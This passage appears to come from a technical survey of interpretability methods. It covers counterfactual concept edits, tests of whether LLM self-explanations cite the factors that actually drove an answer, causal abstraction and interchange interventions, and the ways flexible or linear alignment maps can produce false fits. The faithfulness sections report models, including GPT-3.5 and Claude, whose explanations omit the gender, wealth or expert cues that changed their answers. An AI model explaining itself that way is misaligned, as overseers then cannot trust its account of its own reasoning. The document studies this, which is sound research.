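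This matters for Toker and colleagues' claims about demographic concepts. They measured each model's sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in its output probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. They trained Qwen-2.5 on the generated data but used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them on it. The last column gives the effect on the true label in the causal model.

| Task and concept | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Causal model |
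|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence: race | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| violence: gender | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| violence: age | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| violence: department | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| applicants: race | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| applicants: gender | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| applicants: age | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| applicants: education | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

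Toker and colleagues conclude that the models not trained on the invented data are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The evidence for this is thin. Llama responded about equally weakly to every concept in the violence data, including department. GPT-4o was more sensitive to race there than the causal model was, although this may be because changing a nurse's race can also change the department, to which GPT-4o responded strongly. Neither model had seen the invented data, so there was no reason to expect them to match its equations. Testing for a special insensitivity to race or gender would require changing race or gender while keeping the other concepts fixed.

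### Do language models cite the concepts that moved them?

A language model can also explain its own answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

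To measure this, Matton and colleagues have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one of them is different or missing. They define the effect of concept C on question x as

CE(x, C) = average over the new values c′ of D(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x)),

where P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. They compare this with how often the model's explanations present C as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts, from −1 to 1.

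In one question, two men volunteer at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and a rich man double-checks the oven. The question is which of them is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| what they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
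| how wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and described the question as ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the "undetermined" answers. Matton and colleagues attribute this effect to safety training.

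GPT-3.5 gets a high score on this question even though it almost never mentions wealth, which had a large effect, because a correlation can be high as long as the most influential concept is mentioned most. The scores for single questions are also imprecise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45 on this question although all three effects were 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. Its score must come largely from the other questions, because the statistical method shares information between them.

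On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the models may not rank in this order, and all three models are now old. Individual failures are more informative. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

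*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard: an explanation should mention a change to the prompt if and only if that change altered the decision. Each failure to mention such a change counts against the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model propose an edit that would change its own answer, then checks whether it does. It scores agreement with people's reasons separately, which is sensible because a model may correctly report that it relied on something no person would.

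*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to self-explanations. It tests whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and reports that it does. This makes the explanations useful, but a false explanation can also pass the test, as "because it is an octagon" would on data set B.

A model can also state its reasons before it answers. Suppose it writes "colour: red" and then "stop". The answer agrees with the stated reason, but the model may have based the answer directly on the picture. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore changes the intermediate statement, which in this example would become "colour: blue", and checks whether the answer changes to match. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined five models for internal features that were active both when the model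 answered at once and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared features often lowered the probability of the answer, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect only from 50 to 54 per cent.

An explanation that omits a cause is also hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked to explain their answers, the explanations from three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and those from the fourth in 6.4 per cent. The explanations were incomplete, but Eftekharizadeh points out that the calculation behind them could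 still have used the expert's opinion. Finding the opinion in the activations would not show whether it did. In one model, changing a direction that recovered the opinion very accurately also affected the explanation, but changing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect.

### A graph of concepts

All these tests treat concepts as separate influences on the output. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to find out how the concepts also influence one another inside the model's reasoning. Their method has four steps:

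1. The model classifies a set of texts, and its own answers replace the true labels.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and says for each text which classes each concept supports. A headache might support both migraine and sinusitis.
3. The model rewrites each text to change one concept, then rewrites the result to change another, and so on. These chains supply combinations of concepts that the original texts lack.
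4. An algorithm for causal discovery uses the patterns of dependence in the enlarged collection to draw arrows between concepts and from concepts to the output.

In the third step, the method keeps a new text only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. This tolerance allows for concepts that naturally change together, but it also lets in accidental changes. In one example, a patient's headache gets worse in the light. The rewritten text removes the sensitivity to light but adds that the headache began that morning, which could affect a diagnosis.

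Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues check how well the concepts with arrows to the output predict that output. For diagnoses by Gemini 2 Flash, these concepts predicted 67 per cent of the answers, compared with an average of 61 per cent for other sets of concepts. The advantage appeared for all three models and all three tasks. But with three possible diagnoses, 67 per cent is about halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. The check also measures only prediction, so it cannot confirm that the output depends on the concepts with arrows to it.

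The model classifies a text in response to one prompt and labels its concepts in response to another, so the graph describes how the model's answers to separate questions vary together. The answers may vary together because the model uses those concepts when it classifies, but the model could also classify in some other way and still give matching answers about the symptoms.

### Concepts missing from the list

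A method can rank every listed concept correctly and still miss the one that decided the case. One version of the patch network outputs "stop" only for scarlet in dim pictures. If the list contains only colour and shape, an explanation that ranks colour first is order-faithful but omits brightness. CEBaB's four concepts do not include the length of a review, so it cannot show whether BERT also responds to length. Matton and colleagues use GPT-4o to list what a question contains, and its list might omit the order of the answer options.

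We can check whether a list of concepts is complete by keeping all the listed concepts fixed and changing everything else, which is the reverse of the usual experiment. This is Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance. LIBERTy suits this test because GPT-4o can write many texts with the same concept values but different personas and templates. If a model's output varies among those texts, it depends on something not on the list. If the output doesn't vary, the list is complete for texts of that kind, although it may still omit a property that all of them share.

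## When does a causal model made of concepts match the inside of a network?

Editing an input can show that a network's output depends on a concept, but not how the network computes the output from that concept. Two networks can give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. To explain those steps, researchers write a small causal model whose variables are concepts, then check whether changes inside the network have the effects the model predicts. When they do, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

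*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z, so the causal model has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z. Suppose we suspect that some group of activations carries S. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), then run it again with those activations replaced by their values on (4, 5, 6). If they carry S, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If they carry only x, it changes to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the rest of the network ignores them, it stays at 6, even if a probe could recover x + y from them perfectly.

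This replacement is called an interchange intervention. We run the network on the base input, here (1, 2, 3), and take the new activations from the source input.

### The matching condition

A causal model consists of variables and rules, where each rule computes one variable from others. The high-level model H has a few variables, such as S. The low-level model L is the network. It has a variable for every activation, and its rules are the weighted sums and nonlinear functions that compute the activations.

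Two maps connect the models. The first, τ, translates the network's activations into values for the high-level variables. The second, ω, translates interventions, so that replacing a certain group of activations counts as setting S to 9. Both follow from an alignment map, which specifies the activations that stand for each variable and how to read them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

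τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers.

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and "Run" means computing the values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene in the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. Both sides must give the same result. If we only set the input, the condition requires only that the two models agree on ordinary inputs. Interventions on intermediate variables make the condition stricter than a test of prediction.

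### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike, and so are a circle paired with a square and a star paired with a moon. A pair of circles and a star paired with a moon are not alike.

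In the simplest version, each object is 0 or 1. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, M₁ for "the first pair matches" and M₂ for "the second pair matches", and it answers "alike" if they have the same value. The network has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output:

- a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
- a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- b₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)
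- b₂ = max(0, a₃ + a₄ − a₁ − a₂)
- b₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₂)
- b₄ = max(0, a₃ + a₄)
- y = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 0.99b₃ − 0.99b₄)

We read y = 0 as "alike" and anything higher as "not alike".

The units a₁ and a₂ together carry M₁. Both are 0 if the first pair matches. Otherwise, they have the same values as the pair, (1, 0) or (0, 1). The units a₃ and a₄ carry M₂ in the same way.

To check the answers, we need only the sums a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄. Each sum is 0 for a matched pair and 1 for an unmatched one. If both sums are 0, every later unit is 0 and so is y. If both sums are 1, then b₁ and b₂ are 0 while b₃ and b₄ are 1, so the weighted sum is −1.98 and y is 0. If only one sum is 1, then one of b₁ and b₂ is 1 and one of b₃ and b₄ is 1, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

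For the interchange intervention, we can use (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and replace only a₁ and a₂.

| Run | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
| source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| base with a₁ and a₂ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | alike |

In the high-level model, the base's first pair matches and its second doesn't. If we set M₁ to "no match", neither pair matches and the answer becomes "alike", as it does in the network. The base and the source both give "not alike" when run normally, so the network can't have got the new answer by copying the source's answer.

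The source (0, 1, 0, 0) would have supplied 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, but the result would have been the same because the later units depend only on the sum of a₁ and a₂. The same reasoning applies to every other base and source, so the high-level model is an exact abstraction of this network.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks any alignment of this kind into three operations. The first is to ignore variables, as we did with b₁ to b₄, which have no counterpart in the high-level model. The second is to combine several variables into one, as we did with a₁ and a₂. The third is to merge values, as we did by counting both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as "no match". The paper connects ignoring variables to stability, because a cause has to work reliably whatever the ignored variables do. It connects merging values to proportionality, using Yablo's pigeon as the example.

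Merging values can fail for activations that no input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard read M₁ from the network by checking whether a₁ and a₂ are equal. If both were 1, they would count as a match. But the later units would receive a sum of 2 and, with a matched second pair, give y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "not alike", as though the first pair did not match. No input produces this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. *Causal Abstraction* therefore limits the alignment to activations that some input produces, and the claim that a₁ and a₂ carry M₁ applies only to those activations.

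### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match a simple high-level model exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If this accuracy is 1 for every variable and every combination of base and source, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

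A network can behave perfectly and still score below 1. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two intermediate activations,

u = 0.45p + 0.05q and v = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and it outputs "true" if u + v is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. The hypothesis is that u carries p and v carries q.

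Each activation has 16 combinations of base and source, making 32 in all, and the network's output matches the high-level model's on 26 of them (81.25 per cent). One failure has (true, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source. Since p is true in both, replacing u should not change the output. But u falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the sum falls to exactly 1, and the output becomes "false". The two values of u that correspond to "p is true" lead to different outputs, so the high-level variable leaves out a detail the output depends on.

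The score of 81.25 per cent makes the hypothesis look better than it is. The high-level model predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 interventions, and the network's output matches every time. It predicts "true" for the other eight, and the network's output matches in only two. In those two, the base and the source are the same input, so the intervention changes nothing. Always guessing "false" would score 75 per cent. As with completeness scores, we need to know what an uninformative guess would achieve.

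Geiger, Wu and colleagues then adjusted the weights once, training the network to give the high-level model's answer after an intervention. The score rose to 100 per cent. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so no test of its ordinary behaviour could have detected the change.

### Directions instead of neurons

So far, each high-level variable has had its own activations. Training gives a network no reason to keep concepts apart in this way, and one activation can take part in representing several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with another network for "p and q". Its activations are

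u = 0.94p − 0.34q and v = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if u + v is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If we plot (p, q) as a point, the network rotates it by 20 degrees.

Suppose we guess that u carries p. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace u. The new u is 0.60 and v stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". It should have been "true", since p is now 1 and q was 1 already. But the inputs are still there in the combinations

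0.94u + 0.34v = p and 0.94v − 0.34u = q,

apart from rounding. If we replace the first combination with its value on the source, keep the second, and convert back, we get u = 0.60 and v = 1.28. The sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as it should be. The model fits once we look along the right directions in the space of activations, though it doesn't fit either activation.

Distributed alignment search finds a rotation by trial and adjustment, because nobody could guess it in a layer with hundreds of activations. It starts with some rotation, replaces rotated values from many bases with those from sources, and compares the network's outputs with the high-level model's predictions. It then changes the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The investigator still chooses the high-level model, the layer and the number of directions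 for each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number. Directions that belong to no variable keep their values from the base. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these directions as the place for activity that has no effect on the behaviour under study.

In a 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that had learned the task with two pairs, using random lists of numbers as the objects. In the first layer, directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" reached an accuracy of 1.00. The best groups of whole neurons found by a search reached 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 0.73. A rival model, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing later, reached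 about 0.5, no better than chance.

They also tested whether the directions they had found for "the first pair matches" merely stored the two objects. If so, a further search within those directions should have found a part that carried the first object. The search found no such part, with an accuracy of 0.51.

The result was different for BERT, a language model that had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had two variables, one for whether the first word implies the second (every taxi is a car) and one for whether the sentences contain "not". The high-level model also scored 1.00, but part of the directions for the first variable encoded the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. The layer seems to store the two words rather than the relation between them, so a perfect score does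 not show that the network has already computed the relation.

As a check, they ran the search on an untrained network that performed at chance. When the hidden layer was small, the search could not raise the accuracy. When the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the search could raise it by picking out useful directions from random structure. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the search has many directions to choose from. If the alignment can be any function, a match is almost guaranteed.

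### What an imperfect score allows

Millière and Buckner describe research on large language models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, because we shouldn't expect exact matches there. The usual view of imperfect scores, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' 2022 paper, is that the higher the score, the more justified we are in reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network.

That seems right for predictions about interventions like those tested. If the score is 0.95, we can expect the high-level model to be wrong about one in twenty of them. It is less clear what we can conclude from the score about a particular decision, since the failures may be concentrated in inputs like the one behind it, as they were in the cases where "p and q" should have been true. *Causal Abstraction* allows summaries other than the average, including the largest disagreement over all the interventions,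 which would reveal such a concentration. To explain a single output, it would make sense to use its input as the base, pair it with many sources, and report the score for those pairs alone.

Researchers also usually estimate the score from a sample, because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. They may stop sampling when the results look good, or test many alignments and report the best. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes statistical guarantees for such scores. The investigator first states which inputs and interventions the score averages over. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the simplest bound requires 738 random interventions to estimate the score to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

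This bound fails if someone keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. One kind works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20, so we can reject the value with 95 per cent confidence if that happens. The investigator may also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the average gives them less weight to correct for the oversampling.

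Asiaee tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, using simplified copies of the network as the high-level model. Of the 512 units in a layer, one copy kept the 256 whose activations varied most. Each intervention set a random selection of these units to their values on another picture.

| Chance of replacing each unit | Estimated score | Certified to be at least 0.90? |
|---|---|---|
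| 10% | 0.990 | yes, after 64 interventions |
| 50% | 0.689 | no |

The betting method needed far fewer interventions than the simpler bound, which took 1,141 to certify the same claim. The comparison between the rows matters more for explanation, because both use the same network and simplified copy, yet the score depends heavily on how much each intervention replaces. A report of "99 per cent accuracy" is therefore incomplete without a description of the interventions used. Asiaee also stresses that the method deals only with estimation. It can show that a score is reliably high, but not that the score measures the right thing or that the high-level model captures the structure we care about.

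### How coarse can the concepts be?

A causal abstraction can merge low-level states only if the differences between them don't change the results of the tested interventions. In the network for pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise "the first pair doesn't match", and exchanging them never changes the answer. This condition is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, limited to a stated range of activations, and List and Menzies call it realisation-insensitivity. Interchange interventions can test for it in practice. They take their replacements from the activations that the network has on actual inputs, which supplies the range that Jäger complained was missing.

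The range is not entirely natural, though, because replacing one group of activations while keeping another may create a combination that no input produces. In the first network for "p and q", u = 0.45 occurs only with v = 0.05, but an intervention can pair it with v = 0.50. Someone could argue that a failure in such a state is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

Like conditional irrelevance, the matching condition rules out concepts that are too coarse but not those that are too fine. In the network for pairs, we could replace M₁ with a variable that has three values, "match", "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and the new model would also be an exact abstraction.

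Another limit is that the test adds something to prediction only if part of the layer keeps its values from the base, as a₃ and a₄ did. Suppose the high-level model of the patch network has only one variable, "red or not", and we align it with both activations in the layer. An interchange intervention then replaces the whole layer, so the network gives the source's output, and the score is the proportion of sources for which the concept predicts that output. Like a completeness score, it is therefore the same for "red or not" and "exact shade", and also for "octagon or not" on data set B. Even when part of the layer keeps its base values, the test can't show which of two properties a variable stands for if they always occur together in the inputs.

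### Representation and error

We have been saying that a₁ and a₂ "carry" or "represent" the fact that the first pair matches. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for claims of this kind. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
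- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding takes three criteria, information, use and misrepresentation, from philosophers of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a strict definition. A successful probe is evidence that an internal state carries information about a property. The system's use of that information helps explain why it succeeds, and interchange interventions test for this use. Misrepresentation helps explain failure. In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has an internal state that stands for "verb" and can occur when the word is a noun.

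The third condition is hard to combine with causal abstraction. Suppose we damage the network for pairs by setting the weight from x₄ to a₄ to 0, so that a₄ is always 0. If the second pair is (0, 1), both a₃ and a₄ are 0, as they are for a matched pair. The network therefore answers "alike" to (0, 0, 0, 1), which is wrong. We would naturally say that it misrepresents the second pair as matching.

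But the original high-level model no longer fits. It incorrectly predicts the results of a quarter of the interchange interventions, those in which the second pair comes from an input where it is (0, 1). We can restore a perfect fit by replacing M₂ with "the second pair matches or is (0, 1)". In this new model, a₃ and a₄ always represent the property correctly, because they are both 0 exactly when it is present. The network still gives the wrong answer to the task, but under the new model this is only because it correctly computes a different function from the one we wanted.

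The same repair is available for any error, since we can add each exception to the definition of the variable. If we always choose the model with the highest score, nothing ever counts as misrepresentation. To say that a network has made a mistake about a concept, we have to prefer a model that fits slightly less well. (A quarter of the interventions is more than slight, but a network that confused one pair among hundreds of shapes would raise the same problem with a score close to 1.)

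Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest some reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so the simple model would describe the behaviour that the network is being corrected towards. The simple model is also easier to state, and a habit of choosing simpler models may lead to better predictions about new inputs. None of these reasons is part of the matching condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) instead drops the third requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves and so needn't appear in a test for whether something is a representation.

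Both models help explain why the damaged network answered "alike" to (0, 0, 0, 1). An intervention supports the explanation "because the network registered the second pair as matching". If we replace a₃ and a₄ with their values for the pair (1, 0), the answer changes to "not alike". The explanation "because the second pair matched" is false, since the pair didn't match. We can use the model with the exception to predict which other inputs will produce the same error.

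## If a flexible enough mapping fits any model to any network, what restores the constraint?

The alignment maps described so far read each concept from whole activations or from weighted sums of them. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated, which makes the test far too easy to pass.

### A false account that fits perfectly

The patch network adds two activations and outputs "stop" if the sum exceeds 1. Suppose someone claims that it instead computes whether the shade is light, separately computes whether it is scarlet or navy, and outputs "stop" if the two results match.

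| Shade | Activations | Light? | Scarlet or navy? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9, 0.6 | yes | yes | stop |
| crimson | 0.5, 0.7 | no | no | stop |
| navy | 0.2, 0.1 | no | yes | go |
| sky | 0.1, 0.4 | yes | no | go |

This account gives the right output for every shade, although the network computes neither answer. We can test it with a map that turns each pair of activations into the two answers in its row, and back again. We take scarlet as the base and crimson as the source, and replace only the answer about lightness. The answers are now "no" and "yes", which the map turns into navy's activations, so the network outputs "go". The account also predicts "go", because the answers disagree. Every other interchange intervention succeeds too, since each combination of answers belongs to one of the four shades. The false account therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy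 of 100 per cent.

No linear map could achieve this, because with a linear map, exchanging the base and the source reverses the change in the activations. When scarlet takes its lightness from crimson, the sum has to fall by at least 0.5, from 1.5 to 1 or less. When crimson takes its lightness from scarlet, the sum would then rise by the same amount, from 1.2 to at least 1.7, and the network would output "stop", but the account predicts "go".

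### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a free map can fit almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. (An algorithm here is a high-level causal model.) They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
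- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the activations identify the input, the map can recover from them anything the algorithm would compute. It puts the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and stores the rest in the spare coordinate. After an interchange intervention, the coordinates together determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some setting of the activations produces that output, and the map can send the coordinates to that setting. If nothing is replaced, the inverse map restores the original activations and the network gives its ordinary output, so that output must already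 be correct.

So the map can perform all the computation that the algorithm describes, as long as the network preserves the input and can produce every output. These assumptions exclude some cases. The patch network produces the same activations for a scarlet octagon and a scarlet circle, so no map can recover shape from them. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding.

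### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training. They compared maps that select whole activations, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

One task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network well but the third layer much worse, which might have suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer present there. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

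The maps failed for one algorithm, which stores only the first object. It stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear maps were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the maps are strikingly hard to find, but they were hard to find only for this algorithm.

The other task used Pythia, a family of language models. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or the reverse order.

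Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned the task, yet the maps could still fit the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately. A network that cannot do a task isn't using an algorithm that solves it, so even a perfect fit does not show that a network uses the algorithm.

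The complexity of the map may still be informative. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. How well the linear maps fitted followed the model's own performance most closely. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

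### A dilemma about maps

If we allow only linear maps, we may miss a concept that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector in their activations encodes a symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence, so no linear map can separate the positions. They knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but that may partly be because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps.

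If we allow any map, we'll find the concept whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. One compromise is to accept a more complex map only when it improves the fit enough, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much is enough. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and never settled it, and it arises again with completeness scores because the map they use is unconstrained.

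Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if a physical system computes something whenever its states can be mapped onto the steps of a program, then almost any system computes almost anything. A rock warming up, for example, passes through a series of states that we could label as the steps of an addition. David Chalmers replied that different parts of the program must correspond to different parts of the system, with matching causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem is stronger than the old arguments because its maps satisfy causal requirements of this kind.

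They accept the conclusion and keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains what it does. Suppose a circuit computes whether the first pair of objects matches, and then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. We can still map "the second pair matches" onto this circuit, because it follows from the other two values. If the answer is "alike", the second pair matches exactly when the first does. But to change the value for one pair and keep the value for the other, an experimenter sometimes has to rewrite both of the circuit's variables. We might therefore hesitate to explain the circuit's success by saying that it compares the second pair.

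### Are linear maps safe?

Even a linear map can produce an effect that does not occur when the network runs normally. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three units:

- The first unit copies the input, but nothing later depends on it.
- The second unit affects the output, but is always 0 for ordinary inputs.
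- The third unit copies the input and affects the output.

The output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we take 3 as the source input and replace the activations along the direction halfway between the first two units. The units become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as though we had replaced the third unit. The first unit doesn't affect the output, but the difference in it between the two inputs has made the second unit, normally 0, nonzero. We can detect this by repeating the intervention without the first unit's part of the direction. The second unit is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

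Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right name. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing the activations along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while replacing all of that layer's activations increased it by only 8 per cent. Such a gap suggests that an intervention may be misleading but does not prove it, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its location. In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such a direction is not necessarily misleading.

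*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider problem. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs by one property with a causally unrelated direction that changes the output. The second direction may be active in ordinary use, unlike in the three-unit network.

We can build one in the patch network by adding a third activation, which is 1 for octagons and 0 for circles and which the rest of the network ignores. When an investigator replaces one coordinate of a linear map, the activations h change from those of the base, h_b, to

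h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

where h_s are the source's activations. The direction r determines what the intervention reads from the two inputs, and w determines what it changes. The two can differ, as long as r · w = 1. If r is (0, 0, 1) and w is (0.5, 0.5, 1), the intervention reads the shape and changes all three activations. A navy circle that takes its shape from an octagon goes from (0.2, 0.1, 0) to (0.7, 0.6, 1). The first two activations now add up to 1.3, so the network outputs "stop". A scarlet octagon that takes its shape from a circle goes to (0.4, 0.1, 0) and gets "go". On data set B, where every octagon is red and every circle is blue, the model "octagons get 'stop'" therefore scores 100 per cent, even though the network ignores shape.

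Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever three conditions hold: one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and each group is compact enough relative to the distance between the groups. A rotation is more restrictive because the two directions must be the same, but they prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

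They then looked for these features in language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After rotating the activations, the map could apply any reversible linear function to two of the coordinates. One task used a deliberately absurd rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, as in "the woman next to the counter", so a model that follows English grammar should always prefer "is" to "are". They still found a feature in a Pythia model that appeared to make the verb depend on gender.

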